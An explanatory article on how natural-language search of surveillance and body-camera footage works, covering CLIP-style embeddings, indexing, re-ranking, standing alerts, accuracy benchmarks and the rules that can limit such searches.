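# Natural-language search of surveillance footage and the rules that govern it

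## What changed when footage became searchable by description

Natural-language footage search lets people find moments in recorded or live video by typing a description in ordinary words. An operator, the person at the search screen, types a query such as "man in a red jacket carrying a ladder", and software returns the clips that fit it best, each with a time and a camera location. The query searches a camera archive, which may hold the recordings of a single doorbell or of thousands of street, shop and bus cameras. Previously, an operator could watch the recordings or choose from a short menu of labels that software had already attached to the video.

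In many criminal cases, police have a spoken description of the suspect but no photograph to search with, as Li, Xiao and colleagues (2017) point out in *Person Search with Natural Language Description*. In a burglary case, for example, a witness might have seen a man in a red jacket carry a ladder down an alley and climb a fence one evening in the past month. The witness did not know him and took no picture. The detective can collect a month of video from 280 cameras in the district, which comes to about 200,000 hours.

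### Watching the recordings

The detective could watch all of it, as London's Metropolitan Police once did with an archive of the same size. After the 2011 riots, the force gathered more than 200,000 hours of video from shops, local authorities, buses and mobile phones. O'Mahony and Berkoff's *Metropolitan Police makes huge advances in use of CCTV in investigations*, an interview with the officer in charge, describes the process. Officers viewed everything once and gave a reference number to each person they saw committing an offence. A colleague then went back through the footage to track that person from place to place, which could take several hundred hours. The team reached 633 officers and staff at its peak, some of whom viewed footage for eight to ten hours a day, and the force trained 60 members of the public to help.

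It worked. The police made more than 4,700 arrests, and 82% of the prosecutions succeeded. But the force was investigating over 4,000 offences. For one burglary, a single detective watching the footage at normal speed for eight hours a day would need about 25,000 days, or 68 years without a day off. In practice, the detective would pull footage from the cameras nearest the alley, guess the likeliest evenings, fast-forward through those, and skip the rest. Fatigue would also reduce the detective's attention. *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance* (Stanley, 2019), a report for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), cites US Justice Department advice that most people's attention falls well below an acceptable level after 20 minutes at a monitor.

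People watching footage can recognise a wide range of things, such as a ladder, without being prepared for each one.

### Choosing from a menu

With an attribute filter, software processes the video in advance. It finds each person and vehicle and attaches labels from a fixed list, such as "male", "red" or "backpack", and the operator later picks the labels to search for. Stanley describes a product of the time, BriefCam, that could clear a street scene of everything except red cars, or cars turning right, or cyclists, or women. For the burglary, the detective would pick "male" and "red" and perhaps "jacket", and get every man in a red jacket who passed any of the 280 cameras in a month. That is far less than 200,000 hours of footage, but it could still be thousands of clips. Searching for the ladder might cut them to a handful, but the list has no label for it.

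This generation of software learns each category from examples that people have labelled by hand, and it gives a score for each label in a fixed set. It cannot identify a ladder because the set has no label for ladders. To add one, the vendor would have to gather images of people carrying ladders, pay workers to label them, retrain the model and process the archive again. Stanley reported in 2019 that obtaining the labelled examples was often the hardest part of the job.

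So the menus stayed short. The image collection introduced in *Pedestrian Attribute Recognition* (2024) for training such software has 57 labels, including three age bands, three body sizes (fat, normal and thin), "hat" and "backpack". Earlier collections had between 14 and 76. Canes, crutches, guns and knives rarely appear in them, as Park, Park and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open-Attribute Person Retrieval*, although a cane or a gun narrows a search far more than dark hair does. *POAR* (2023), another paper on recognising pedestrians' features, calls the practice of settling the categories before training the "close-set assumption" and notes that the features of real pedestrians are potentially unlimited.

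Even where the right labels exist, converting a witness's description into them loses information. Li and colleagues measured this loss using people instead of software. They gave online workers either a written description of a person or that person's attribute labels, and asked them to pick the matching picture from a set of 20 that included nine close lookalikes. Workers chose correctly 58.7% of the time with the description and 33.3% with the labels, and searches with the labels took about 20 seconds longer. However, the people who wrote the descriptions were looking at the picture as they wrote, which a witness can't do, so the gap may be smaller in a real investigation.

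### Typing a sentence

With natural-language footage search, the detective types the witness's own words. This depends on a vision-language model, an AI model that learns from images and text together so that it can relate one to the other. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced an influential early one, CLIP, built at OpenAI. The team trained it on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text to work out which text belonged to which image, without giving it a list of categories to learn. CLIP could therefore learn to connect pictures with whatever people mentioned in captions, presumably including ladders and fences. It turns images and sentences into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and a search looks for images whose embeddings are close to the query's. This lets the operator search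 for a new category by typing a description of it.

CLIP equalled an older model on ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples the older model had learned from. Stanley (2025) writes in *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models* that a model of this sort might, for example, find a zebra in a video even if its training included no pictures of zebras, because it has learned from text that a zebra is like a horse with stripes.

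Radford and colleagues also tested CLIP on 515 stills from outdoor surveillance cameras. Given at least six captions per image, it chose the right one 91.8% of the time. When they added a nearly correct caption, such as "parking lot with red car" for a picture with a white car, the figure fell to 51.1%. On small details, such as whether someone was standing in a corner, it did about as well as chance. They still expected models like it to make niche surveillance uses possible where no dataset existed, and to lower the skill needed to build them.

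A later experiment by Park, Park and colleagues comes closer to the detective's problem. They searched some 80,000 test images for 26 everyday attributes, such as jeans or glasses, and for 16 from categories they had kept out of training, including wheelchairs, canes and climbing a fence. An existing system for finding people by description put a correct image first for 20 of the 26 everyday attributes but only 3 of the 16 unfamiliar ones. Plain CLIP did so for 7 of the 16, and a version they had adapted to pay attention to parts of the body did so for 10, with about two thirds of its first five results correct. Sixteen queries is a small test, and they generated some pictures of the rarer things by computer, so real street video may be harder. Still, the results support the main claim for these models, that a search can work for a feature nobody labelled.

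Searching by description lets people look for activities as well as objects. Older detection and tracking software could count and find people but struggled with complex activities, as Park, Li and colleagues note in *ForeSea* (2026). In *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes a Financial Times account of intelligence work in which a European official says, "We are able to look for behaviour, not objects." According to that account, the older tools offered a few dozen preset searches, while officers using the new ones can look for two men handing a bag to each other or a vehicle that has driven past the same spot several times.

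The detective's sentence returns a page of images that someone still has to check. Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025) describes a new search that finds a few dozen relevant images in a few seconds. Its maker, Flock Safety, is best known for licence plate readers, camera systems that photograph passing vehicles and record the plate, time and place. Some of the detective's images will be wrong, such as a man with a plank, or a red jacket and no ladder. The search may also miss the man the detective wants, even if he passed a camera.

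Free-text search also removed a decision that vendors used to make in advance. A vendor that wanted "nervous" on its menu of search categories had to choose to build it, and a customer or regulator could read the menu and object. In 2019 Stanley imagined a future search for nervous-looking Hispanic men in their twenties carrying briefcases. An operator can now type that search without anyone having built a category for it, and software that ranks clips by how closely they match the description will rank some clip first, whether or not nervousness can be seen in video at all.

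### A description is not a face

Face recognition identifies a person by comparing measurements of their face with stored measurements of other faces. A search by description returns everyone who fits the words. The detective's query needs no photograph or database of known people, and it will return window cleaners as well as the burglar. Vendors emphasize this difference. On its page *Flock FreeForm*, for example, Flock Safety advertises a plain-language search of video and plate records that works "without facial recognition".

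A search by description can still easily lead to a person's identity. The detective's clip of the man with the ladder may show his face or his van's number plate, and either can lead to a name. The technology itself doesn't strictly separate faces from descriptions either. Radford and colleagues asked CLIP to name celebrities in photographs, a task they had not specially trained it for, and it chose correctly 59.2% of the time from 100 names and 43.3% from 1,000. Dedicated products did much better in 2021, but the result means that vendors have to choose to exclude faces from description searches and enforce that choice.

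### The limit that labour imposed

Until recently, the work of watching surveillance footage imposed many of the limits that people now want from rules. A 2014 industry study that Stanley cites estimated that the United States had one surveillance camera for every 8.1 people, or around 40 million, and the vast majority of the footage they stored was never watched. Owners kept it in case something went wrong, though Schneier (2019) recalls in *Computers and Video Surveillance* that recordings used to last only a few days because storage was expensive. Some recordings are still kept only briefly, even though storage is now cheaper. The Metropolitan Police system, for example, automatically deletes body-camera recordings within 31 days unless someone has marked them as needed for legal proceedings.

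Axon, the largest US supplier of police cameras, held about 6 terabytes of footage in 2016 and more than 100 petabytes about eight years later, enough for over 5,000 years of high-definition video. Most body-camera footage goes into storage and is never watched, according to NCJA's *Can AI Help Analyze Stockpile of Police Body Cam Footage*, a digest of reporting by the news organisation ProPublica.

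Stanley, borrowing a phrase from a 1989 US Supreme Court decision, says this kept the actions of people on camera "practically obscure". Piecing together one person's day from the recordings took more hours than anyone would spend without a strong reason. The effort involved limited surveillance without any law requiring it, but it hindered legitimate searches as well as abusive ones. It made it hard for an officer to follow a former partner from camera to camera, or to find footage of a burglar carrying a ladder. ProPublica found that few agencies had the resources to examine their body-camera video fully, which is one reason the cameras have not delivered the accountability that their advocates promised. *The Past, Present, and Future of Police Body Cameras* (2025), from the US think tank R Street, counts AI review of those archives among the most promising uses of AI in criminal justice,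 because it may turn up evidence that people would miss.

Software removes most of that cost. In 2025 Stanley put the price of streaming video to a commercial model for analysis at roughly ten cents an hour. At that rate, analyzing the detective's entire month of footage would cost about $20,000, whereas watching it would take 25,000 days. Stanley warned in 2019 that software can also analyze old footage from cameras that had no analytics, so people can become searchable in recordings made when nobody could have afforded to search them.

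According to R Street, the difference between public security and state surveillance depends on the policies that govern the technology rather than on the technology itself. Such policies can apply to a search at four points.

Rules can limit a search at several points, starting with how long the archive's owner keeps the video. If a detective needs a month of footage and the shops delete theirs after a week, three weeks are gone unless the software has kept its index (the stored embeddings, times and camera locations that it searches instead of the video). Rules can also limit who may search, which could be the detective on the case, any officer in the force, or officers elsewhere who share the cameras, and can require a judge's approval first. Finally, they can limit what people may search for. A menu did this by offering only certain terms, but a text box accepts both "man with a ladder"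 and "people leaving the mosque", so any limit has to come from a law, a stated purpose or a block on certain queries.

Searching by description also changed the record an investigation leaves. An investigation that meant watching 200,000 hours of video left traces without anyone trying, in overtime sheets and in the memories of the colleagues who watched it. A search that takes one person a few seconds leaves a trace only if the software keeps a log. The log can record who typed the query, when, in what words, for which case, and what came back.

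## How footage is indexed and matched to a written query

The detective's search takes seconds because the software indexed the footage before the detective typed anything. As video arrived from the 280 cameras, the software picked out each person and vehicle that passed and added an embedding of each to the index, along with the camera, the time and the position in the picture. The software compares the detective's sentence with those entries and fetches video only for the closest ones.

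The Swedish camera maker Axis and the chip maker NVIDIA have published fairly full accounts of how this works. Axis' *Free-text search* (2026) is a white paper about a feature of its video management software, and NVIDIA's *Search Workflow* is a manual for a search system that other companies can install and adapt. Research systems follow much the same order of steps and differ mainly in what they turn into an embedding.

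### From video to index

In each frame of video, a program called a detector draws a box around every person and vehicle it finds. A tracker then links the boxes from frame to frame into a track. At 25 frames a second, a man who takes eight seconds to cross the picture appears in about 200 frames, which the tracker combines into one entry. The tracker handles each camera separately, so a man who passes six cameras leaves at least six unconnected tracks. If he walks behind a parked van, the tracker may lose him and start another track when he comes out.

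In the Axis product, newer cameras detect and track objects themselves, while older ones report only motion and the server identifies what moved. The camera picks one cropped image to represent the whole track, and the server makes one embedding from it. This saves a lot of computing, but a search can find only what is visible in that image. If the crop comes from the moment before a man lifts a ladder off his van, a search for the ladder will probably miss that track. The system also tracks only moving objects, so Axis warns that searches for stationary ones, such as a ladder left against a wall, will mostly fail.

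ForeSea, a research pipeline by Park and colleagues, uses several frames from each track. It samples long tracks more sparsely, so that the model processes about as much data for each track as it would for a single image.

A still picture also shows little of what someone is doing. Axis tells users that this makes it difficult to search for falling, running or stealing. NVIDIA deals with this by keeping two indexes. One holds embeddings of short clips, produced by a model trained on video, and is used to search for actions such as carrying boxes. The other holds embeddings of individual people and objects, and is used to search for clothing, colours and things people carry.

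The software stores each embedding with enough information to find the footage again. In ForeSea, this is the camera, the time and the coordinates of the box. Axis keeps more in the same database, including the type of object, the colours of clothing and vehicles, licence plates and speed. An operator can therefore use both text search and attribute filters, one after the other.

A camera pointed at an empty alley produces almost the same clip all night, so NVIDIA offers an optional step that leaves repetitive clips out of the index. It compares each new clip embedding with the most recent ones, for example the last 60, and skips it if at least three in a row are nearly identical. NVIDIA warns in its manual that this loses information. A search may return only part of a static 30-second scene because the rest was not indexed.

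Indexing takes computing power, and an owner can choose when it happens. The Axis server can make embeddings continuously in the background. If the owner leaves that off, the server makes them when someone first searches a camera's recordings. That first search is slow, but the server saves the embeddings for later searches.

### Comparing a sentence with a clip

A list of three numbers can describe an arrow from the corner of a room to some point in it. A list of 768 numbers describes an arrow in the same way, in a space with 768 dimensions that nobody can picture. The search software turns the detective's sentence into one arrow and checks which of the stored arrows point in nearly the same direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

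```
cos(q, c) = (q₁c₁ + q₂c₂ + … + qₙcₙ) / (|q| × |c|)
```

Here q is the arrow for the query, c is the arrow for the clip, and |q| and |c| are their lengths. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose embeddings had only three numbers and the detective's sentence became (0.6, 0.8, 0). The index holds two clips, (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). All three vectors have length 1, so dividing by their lengths changes nothing. The clip at (0.8, 0.6, 0) scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96, which is an angle of about 16 degrees. The clip at (0, 0.6, 0.8) scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.48, an angle of about 61 degrees. The software lists the clip that scored 0.96 first.

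That calculation doesn't refer to jackets or ladders. In a real embedding, no single number stands for "red", and the meaning is spread over the whole list. Real scores between sentences and pictures are usually much lower than 0.96. The example in the NVIDIA manual sets a minimum score of 0.2, and NVIDIA's system treats a best score below 0.1 as too weak to rely on. According to the manual, the best minimum depends on the footage, so an operator has to find it by trial.

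Without a minimum score, a search for a person carrying a ladder always returns something, even if nobody carried one past any camera that month. *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (2026) addresses the same problem for robots that search their stored pictures for objects. Its system runs a quick similarity search over all the pictures, checks the candidates more closely, and returns either the best match or the answer "absent".

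Some queries mix appearance with action, such as "a man in a red jacket climbing a fence". In NVIDIA's chat mode, a language model splits the sentence into its parts. The software searches the clip index for the climbing, then searches each clip it found for the red jacket, and combines the two by a formula:

```
score = 1 / (60 + rank for the action) + 0.5 × score for the appearance
```

The match for climbing determines which clips make the shortlist. The manual calls the appearance score "normalised", which presumably means that it runs from 0 to 1. If so, appearance almost entirely determines the order in which the detective sees the clips. The best match for climbing gets 1/61, or 0.0164, and the tenth best gets 1/70, or 0.0143, so a difference of 0.005 in the jacket score outweighs that gap. NVIDIA lets customers change the weights, so two installations may rank the same clips differently.

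When a query doesn't include an action, the chat mode searches for each feature separately and combines the results, so a search for a man with a red jacket and a white cap can return men who have only one of the two.

### How training puts pictures and sentences in one space

Cosine similarity is useful only if a model has learned to give similar embeddings to a sentence and a picture that mean the same thing. CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, established the method that most later systems use. Radford and colleagues trained two encoders together, an image encoder that turns a picture into an embedding and a text encoder that does the same for a sentence.

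"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" compares three ways to train a model on captioned pictures. The first model was trained to write each picture's caption. It learned slowly because it had to guess the exact words, and a photograph of a dog on a beach could have many different captions. The second predicted only which words would appear, in any order, and learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times faster. The third was given a batch of pictures and a batch of captions and only had to match them, which made learning about four times more efficient again.

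Each batch contained 32,768 pictures with their captions, which makes more than a billion possible pairings, of which 32,768 are right. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the cosine for the right pairings and lower it for the others. This is contrastive training, and its loss, the number that training tries to make small, is as follows, where N is the number of pairs in the batch and s_ij is the cosine between picture i and caption j:

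```
p(caption i | picture i) = exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ)
p(picture i | caption i) = exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ji / τ)

loss = −(1 / 2N) × Σ_i [ log p(caption i | picture i) + log p(picture i | caption i) ]
```

The top line is the probability the model gives to the right caption for a picture, out of all the captions in the batch. The line below is the probability it gives to the right picture for a caption, out of all the pictures in the batch. The loss is small when both probabilities are near 1 for every pair.

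The temperature, τ, sets how sharply the model separates good matches from poor ones. Suppose the batch held only the two pictures from the example above, which scored 0.96 and 0.48 against the sentence. With τ at 1, the model gives the better match a probability of only 62%. With τ at 0.07, the starting value Radford and colleagues used, the probability is 99.9%. The model adjusts τ during training.

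A search for a ladder can work because of how the team chose its training pictures. It gathered 400 million pairs of pictures and text by looking for text that contained any of 500,000 terms, and took up to 20,000 pairs for each term. The terms included every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, and "ladder" is surely one of them.

Contrastive training may also explain some of CLIP's mistakes. A model hardly needs to encode the colour of the cars to tell a picture of a car park from 32,767 random pictures. The training rewards fine distinctions only when a batch contains similar examples, which may be why CLIP did badly when Radford and colleagues included "red car" among the possible descriptions of a white car. Small words such as "without" can be overlooked in a similar way. NVIDIA lists a known fault in which a search for people without a yellow hat may return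 the same results as a search for people with one.

Later models keep the two encoders and the shared space but change the size, the training data or the loss. Google's SigLIP is trained to classify each pairing as a match or not, independently of the rest of the batch. NVIDIA uses SigLIP's second version by default for people and objects. It produces 1,152 numbers for each, compared with 512 for a small version of CLIP. For video, NVIDIA uses a separate model, Cosmos Embed. Axis uses an open-source model with more than 2.5 billion parameters, compared with 63 million for a smaller CLIP text encoder. The model was trained on billions of pairs, and Axis has trained it further on its own surveillance images. *AiSearch* (2026) describes a search engine that can use a newer kind of embedding model, which accepts a picture, a sentence or both together as the query. Developers make this kind of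 model by retraining a full vision-language model with the contrastive method.

The choice of encoder may matter less than vendors suggest. Park and colleagues tried four encoders in the same pipeline, including SigLIP, its second version and another CLIP successor, and overall accuracy differed by only about a point. But their test videos averaged about six minutes, and a month of footage from hundreds of cameras contains many more lookalikes that an encoder could confuse.

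Finding one person in a collection of pictures from a written description is a research field called text-based person retrieval. Li and colleagues helped to start it in 2017 with a collection that is now a standard test. *SA-Person* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. A detector crops each person out of the pictures. The two encoders start as a copy of CLIP and are then trained further on crops of people paired with written descriptions, along with labels that show which pictures are of the same person. The search uses the cosine ranking described above.

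The standard collection has 40,206 cropped images of people and 80,412 descriptions. Xu and colleagues built a larger one from YouTube videos, with 131,438 people shown in full scenes. They had a model write the descriptions and kept only people whose head and at least one shoulder were visible. Searching footage from a street camera at night is harder, because the description may come from a frightened witness and the recording may show the person only as a dark shape from behind.

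### The size of the index and the cost of doing without one

An index can be much smaller than the video it covers. Suppose a city has 500 cameras, each recording 2,000 tracks a day, and keeps 30 days of footage. That makes 30 million tracks. If each track is stored as one embedding of 768 numbers, at 2 bytes per number, the index takes about 46 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Times, camera names and box coordinates would add a little more. The 360,000 hours of video, at 2 megabits a second, a modest rate for a street camera, would fill about 324 terabytes, or about 7,000 times as much as the index.

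Comparing one query with every track takes 30 million × 768 multiplications, or about 23 billion. A single modern graphics processor can do that in well under a second if the index fits in its memory, and specialised databases save more time by skipping tracks that are clearly far from the query. Searching a month of video takes about as long as searching a day.

The alternative is to keep no index and run a vision-language model over the video for each query. *VESSI* (Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind for police investigators. It samples one frame per second of video, asks the model a yes-or-no question about each frame, such as whether it shows fighting, and saves the frames with the most confident yes answers for a person to review. An advantage over an index is that the model processes every sampled frame with the question already known, so no relevant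 detail is lost to earlier cropping.

It is slow, however. The researchers' top-rated model took 22.82 minutes to get through 155.77 minutes of video, or about 9 minutes of machine time per hour of footage for each question. For the 360,000 hours in the illustration, one such machine would need about six years to answer one question, and as long again for each further question. Cavasin and colleagues give no price in dollars. At the ten cents an hour that Stanley quoted in 2025 for streaming video to a commercial model, a pass over the whole archive would cost about $36,000. A police force might pay that once in a murder inquiry, but not for a routine search for a man with a ladder.

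Building an index also means processing all the footage, with detection and tracking running on every camera all day. But this happens only once for each recording, and later searches take almost no computation.

### A second look at the top results

Most designs combine the two approaches. The index quickly cuts 30 million tracks to a handful, and a slower, better model examines only those. Wu, Wei and Li (2026) argue in *Adaptive Multi-Agent Reasoning for Text-to-Video Retrieval* that running a large model over a whole collection is computationally infeasible.

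NVIDIA calls its second model a critic. It breaks the query into separate conditions, which for the detective might be a man, a red jacket and a ladder, and marks each one true or false for a clip. If every condition holds, the clip gets a green badge that reads "Confirmed". If any condition fails, the badge is red, and the operator can see which one failed. Rejected clips stay on the list, below the confirmed ones. By default, the search returns ten clips and the critic checks only the top five, to reduce computation. The operator can turn the critic off for a quicker answer.

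Xu and colleagues use the second model to reorder the search results. Their first stage uses only the description of the person's appearance to find the ten closest crops. A general vision-language model then receives the whole description and the ten full scenes, with a box around each candidate, and ranks them again. Because this stage uses the surroundings, a phrase like "beside a parked van" can distinguish two men in red jackets. In one version of their test, reordering raised the share of queries with the right person ranked first from 61% to 77%. The share with that person anywhere in the ten stayed at 88%, because reordering cannot recover a track that the index search left out.

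A search system can also retry a query in different words. In the system that Wu and colleagues built for general video collections, one model examines the top 50 clips and keeps those that match. A controlling model then decides whether to go further down the list or rewrite the query. It keeps a record of the earlier wordings and how many good clips each produced, which helps it choose wording that the index handles well. The process can run for 60 rounds, covering at most 3,000 clips in collections of a million or more. If a detective typed "man with ladder", such software would search for that, then for a phrase the detective hadn't typed, such as "person carrying long metal object", and report what it found.

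ForeSea also uses its second model, a video model, to answer questions. It gives the model its three best clips and the coordinates of the person in each, and the model returns an answer with the times of the events it used. More clips gave slightly better answers but less exact times, so Park and colleagues chose three.

### Crops, whole frames and written captions

The designs so far mostly index people. Researchers working on general video search have added many other kinds of information, such as neighbouring clips, audio and machine-written captions. *Leveraging Auxiliary Information in Text-to-Video Retrieval* (Fragomeni, Damen and Wray, 2025) reviews 81 papers that do so. For surveillance, the main choices are whether to embed the person or the whole picture, and whether to store embeddings or text.

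A crop of one person matches descriptions of clothing and handheld objects well, but it excludes the surroundings. Axis advises its users to leave out words such as "park" or "beach" because the model may never have received that part of the picture. An index of crops would probably do badly with "people leaving the mosque" for the same reason.

Whole frames keep the setting and the other people in it, but they take more storage. At one frame a second, the 500 cameras in the illustration would produce about 1.3 billion frames in 30 days, and the index would grow from 46 gigabytes to about 2 terabytes. A single embedding also has to cover everything in the frame, and each person is only a small part of it. When Park and colleagues compared the two, crops did better on questions about finding a particular person, whole frames did better at identifying when something happened, and a mixture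 of both did best overall, all by small margins. They also found that the final model answered worse when it received only the cropped person, and best when it received the full frames with the position of the box written as text.

A caption index stores text descriptions instead of embeddings. A vision-language model describes each clip when the video comes in, and the system searches those descriptions. *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* compares captions with CLIP embeddings on the same set of images. Captions took longer to prepare, but they captured content that the embeddings missed and returned more varied candidates. CLIP searches tended to return neighbouring frames from one moment.

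Captions have much the same weakness as the old menus. If a model writes "a man walks down an alley" and leaves out the ladder, no later search of the text will find it. Park and colleagues tested a version of their system that relied only on model-written captions, and it did clearly worse than versions that used the video. A version that used captions written by people did much better than any of them. This shows that good descriptions can capture much of what a search needs, but the test favored the human captions because the researchers had generated the questions from them.

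### An agent that writes its own database queries

OmniEye, a system for police body-camera video, uses written records and then checks them against the footage. Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues (2026) built it with the Rochester, New York, police department, which has more than 90,000 recordings. Confidentiality rules kept the footage off outside servers, so the researchers designed the system to run on one ordinary graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. The department does not yet use it every day.

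The software cuts each recording into 30-second windows that overlap by five seconds, so that a short event on a boundary appears whole in at least one window. It gives a model one frame per second and the sound. The model returns a record with a fixed set of fields, including descriptions of what is visible and what is audible, a transcript, the number of people, yes-or-no fields such as whether someone has drawn a weapon, and a score for how unusual the window is. Because the model receives picture and sound together, it can also flag windows where the two do not match, such as a calm scene with shouting.

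On the small card, the model produces about nine tokens, or pieces of words, per second. Reusing text from the previous window makes this 50% faster. Even at the faster speed, a record that reached the 2,048-token limit would take about two and a half minutes to generate and cover 25 seconds of new footage. Most records are presumably shorter, and the department can use bigger machines for its archive.

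The records go into an ordinary database stored in a single file. Each record contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so if a record is later changed, a check will find where the change was made. Officers can correct a field, but the software keeps the original beside the correction.

For searching text, OmniEye uses BM25, a long-established formula that scores a document by how often the query's words occur in it. Rare words count for more, according to this weight, where N is the number of windows and n is the number that contain the word:

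```
weight = ln( (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) + 1 )
```

The researchers' test run produced 17,096 windows. If "officer" appeared in half of them, it would get a weight of 0.69, while "holster", appearing in ten, would get 7.4. A window whose description includes "holster" will therefore rank near the top of a search for both words. BM25 can match different endings of the same word, but unlike an embedding search, it does not connect "pistol" with "gun". Keita and colleagues make up for this with a catalogue of common events, each with its own list of words and fields to look for. For anything outside the catalogue, the system uses the user's own terms.

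An officer can type a question in plain language, and a language model agent, which chooses its own steps, translates it into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The query can select, for example, every window after the twelfth minute that shows a drawn weapon and has a high score for unusualness. A vector comparison could not express the time condition, and this combination of conditions would not have been available in a menu.

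The records were written before anyone asked a question, so the agent must check the video again before it may cite a window. In the researchers' example, a reviewer wants to know whether any officer drew a firearm during a shift. The database returns, say, nine windows. The agent reruns the model on the pictures and sound of the six most promising, asking specifically whether a firearm is out and who has it. The results are four yes, one no and one unsure. The agent drafts an answer that cites five windows, including one it never re-examined, and a filter deletes that citation and the sentence that relied on it. The reviewer gets four citations that open the matching 30 seconds of video.

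This rule prevents the system from citing footage that the model never processed. The model can still be wrong about a window it re-examined. The agent can re-examine at most six windows per question, so three of the nine candidates in the example went unchecked. The limit hardly matters to a reviewer who wants to know whether an event happened at all, but a reviewer who wants to know how many times it happened could get too low a number.

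### Queries that stay active

A standing query applies the same comparison to new video as it arrives. The software stores the description's embedding and computes its cosine with the embedding of each new track that enters the index. It raises an alert when the score passes a set minimum, because the list of results is never complete and so can't be ranked. In the illustration, the 500 cameras produce a million tracks a day, or about 12 a second, and each comparison takes 768 multiplications, so a thousand descriptions could stay active at once with very little more computation than one.

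NVIDIA's version for live video sends the question to a vision-language model instead. The system in its *Real-Time Alert Workflow* lets an operator create, list and delete lasting rules for a camera by writing requests in ordinary language. It takes frames continuously from the stream, and the operator can rewrite the prompt that tells the model what to look for. This design can cope with conditions that cosine similarity handles badly, but each rule needs far more computation. At the speed Cavasin and colleagues measured, a machine checking one frame a second from each camera could keep up with about seven cameras for one question, so 500 cameras would need more than 70 machines.

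Another NVIDIA design avoids most of that processing. An object detector runs on the stream, a simple program raises an alert based on the detections, and the vision-language model checks only the video for that alert. Search of recorded footage also combines a stage that takes little computation with a more careful one.

A detective who searches once gets one page of results to review, but a query that stays active keeps producing errors. If it wrongly matches one in every 10,000 tracks, a million tracks a day will produce 100 false alerts daily until someone deletes the query. Raising the minimum match score would reduce false alerts, but the system would also miss more of the right tracks.

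### A photograph as the query

The image encoder and the text encoder produce embeddings in the same space, so an operator can search with an image instead of a sentence. In NVIDIA's system, the operator can pause a clip from the results, and the software draws a box around each person and object in the frame. When the operator clicks on one, the software takes the embedding it already holds for that person or object, finds the nearest embeddings in the index, and returns those tracks with their times. Axis also offers search by visual similarity.

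Once a search for "a man in a red jacket" finds the right man, the detective can search again using the embedding of that track. The embedding holds far more detail than the written query, such as his build, the cut of his jacket and the bag on his shoulder. The nearest matches are likely to be the same man in the same clothes on other cameras, which links the six separate tracks the trackers produced. This search doesn't require his name or use face recognition.

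The search still compares appearance, so if a man in a red jacket wears a different coat the next day, a stranger in a red jacket may well rank above him. Xu and colleagues describe extra training that uses labels identifying each person. Models trained this way should be better at grouping pictures of the same person, and therefore at following an individual.

A query can also combine a photograph with text. ForeSea accepts a photograph with a question such as "When did this person enter the building?" Most of the other video models that Park and colleagues tested did worse when a photograph replaced the written description of the person.

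Axis tells its customers that its embeddings are abstract, contain nothing readable about hair or clothing that could identify a specific person, and are useful only for comparison with other embeddings. That is true of a single embedding, but the software finds the same man on another camera by comparing embeddings. Whether that makes them biometric data depends on the legal definition. A man's stored embedding can also serve as a standing query, as a sentence can, so that the software raises an alert whenever someone who looks like him walks past a camera.

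## How often the results are right

A search will return some wrong clips and miss some right ones. Precision is the share of returned clips that are right, and recall is the share of all the right clips that the search returns. Suppose a man with a ladder passed the cameras ten times, and a search returns 20 clips, six of which show him. Precision is 6/20, or 30%, and recall is 6/10, or 60%. The operator can work out the precision by watching the 20 clips, but would need to know about the four missing clips to work out the recall.

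Returning more clips usually raises recall and lowers precision. A search that returned every track in the archive would have perfect recall but be useless. A single accuracy figure therefore means little unless the reader knows what the testers counted and how much footage they searched.

### A benchmark made from surveillance footage

Park and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm built a benchmark called ForeSeaQA to go with their ForeSea search pipeline. It has 1,041 questions about recordings in UCF-Crime, a public collection of surveillance video. The median recording lasts a little over four minutes and the longest about 35. All of them are 320 by 240 pixels, about a twenty-seventh of the pixel count of full high definition.

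People had already written timed captions for these recordings. A language model picked out each mention of a person in the captions, such as "man in white shirt", and grouped the mentions of the same person. An image model then drew a box around that person in the video and checked that the cropped picture showed the right one. The language model used the captions to write questions, each with a right answer, some plausible wrong answers and the times when the evidence appears in the video. Human reviewers threw out half of the questions. Another model compared the rest with the video, and people corrected the mismatches.

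Questions about a particular person come in two versions, one that describes the person in words and one that supplies the cropped picture. ForeSea answered 66.0% correctly, averaged over the two versions, but the score varied a great deal with the kind of question:

| Question type | What it asks | Right, worded query | Right, photo query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Whether a person or moment appears in the video | 72.0% | 60.5% |
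| Activity | What one person did | 56.0% | 60.0% |
| Event | What a group of people did | 91.0% | 85.0% |
| Temporal | What happened before or after something else | 62.0% | 56.0% |
| Counting | How many people or events there were | 43.2% | not asked |
| Anomaly | What was unusual | 75.9% | not asked |

The system also had to give the start and end times of its evidence. Park and colleagues scored this by intersection over union (IoU), which is the time that two intervals share divided by the total time they cover between them. If a man enters a shop at 10:00:00 and leaves at 10:00:20, and the system answers 10:00:15 to 10:00:35, the intervals share 5 seconds and cover 35, so the IoU is 14%. ForeSea averaged 13.6%. It often chose the right answer but identified the wrong part of the video or only a small portion of the right part.

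The search questions most closely resemble a detective's task. When the query was a photograph, the video model that ForeSea uses answered 49.5% of them correctly by itself, working from the whole recording. Its accuracy rose to 60.5% when ForeSea first retrieved the three best clips and gave it only those. For worded queries, retrieval raised accuracy from 63.5% to 72.0%.

Over all the worded questions, however, the model scored slightly higher without retrieval (67.7%) than with it (66.7%). It can process a whole recording of a few minutes, so leaving most of it out gains little. It could not process a whole month of video, so it would need retrieval for that.

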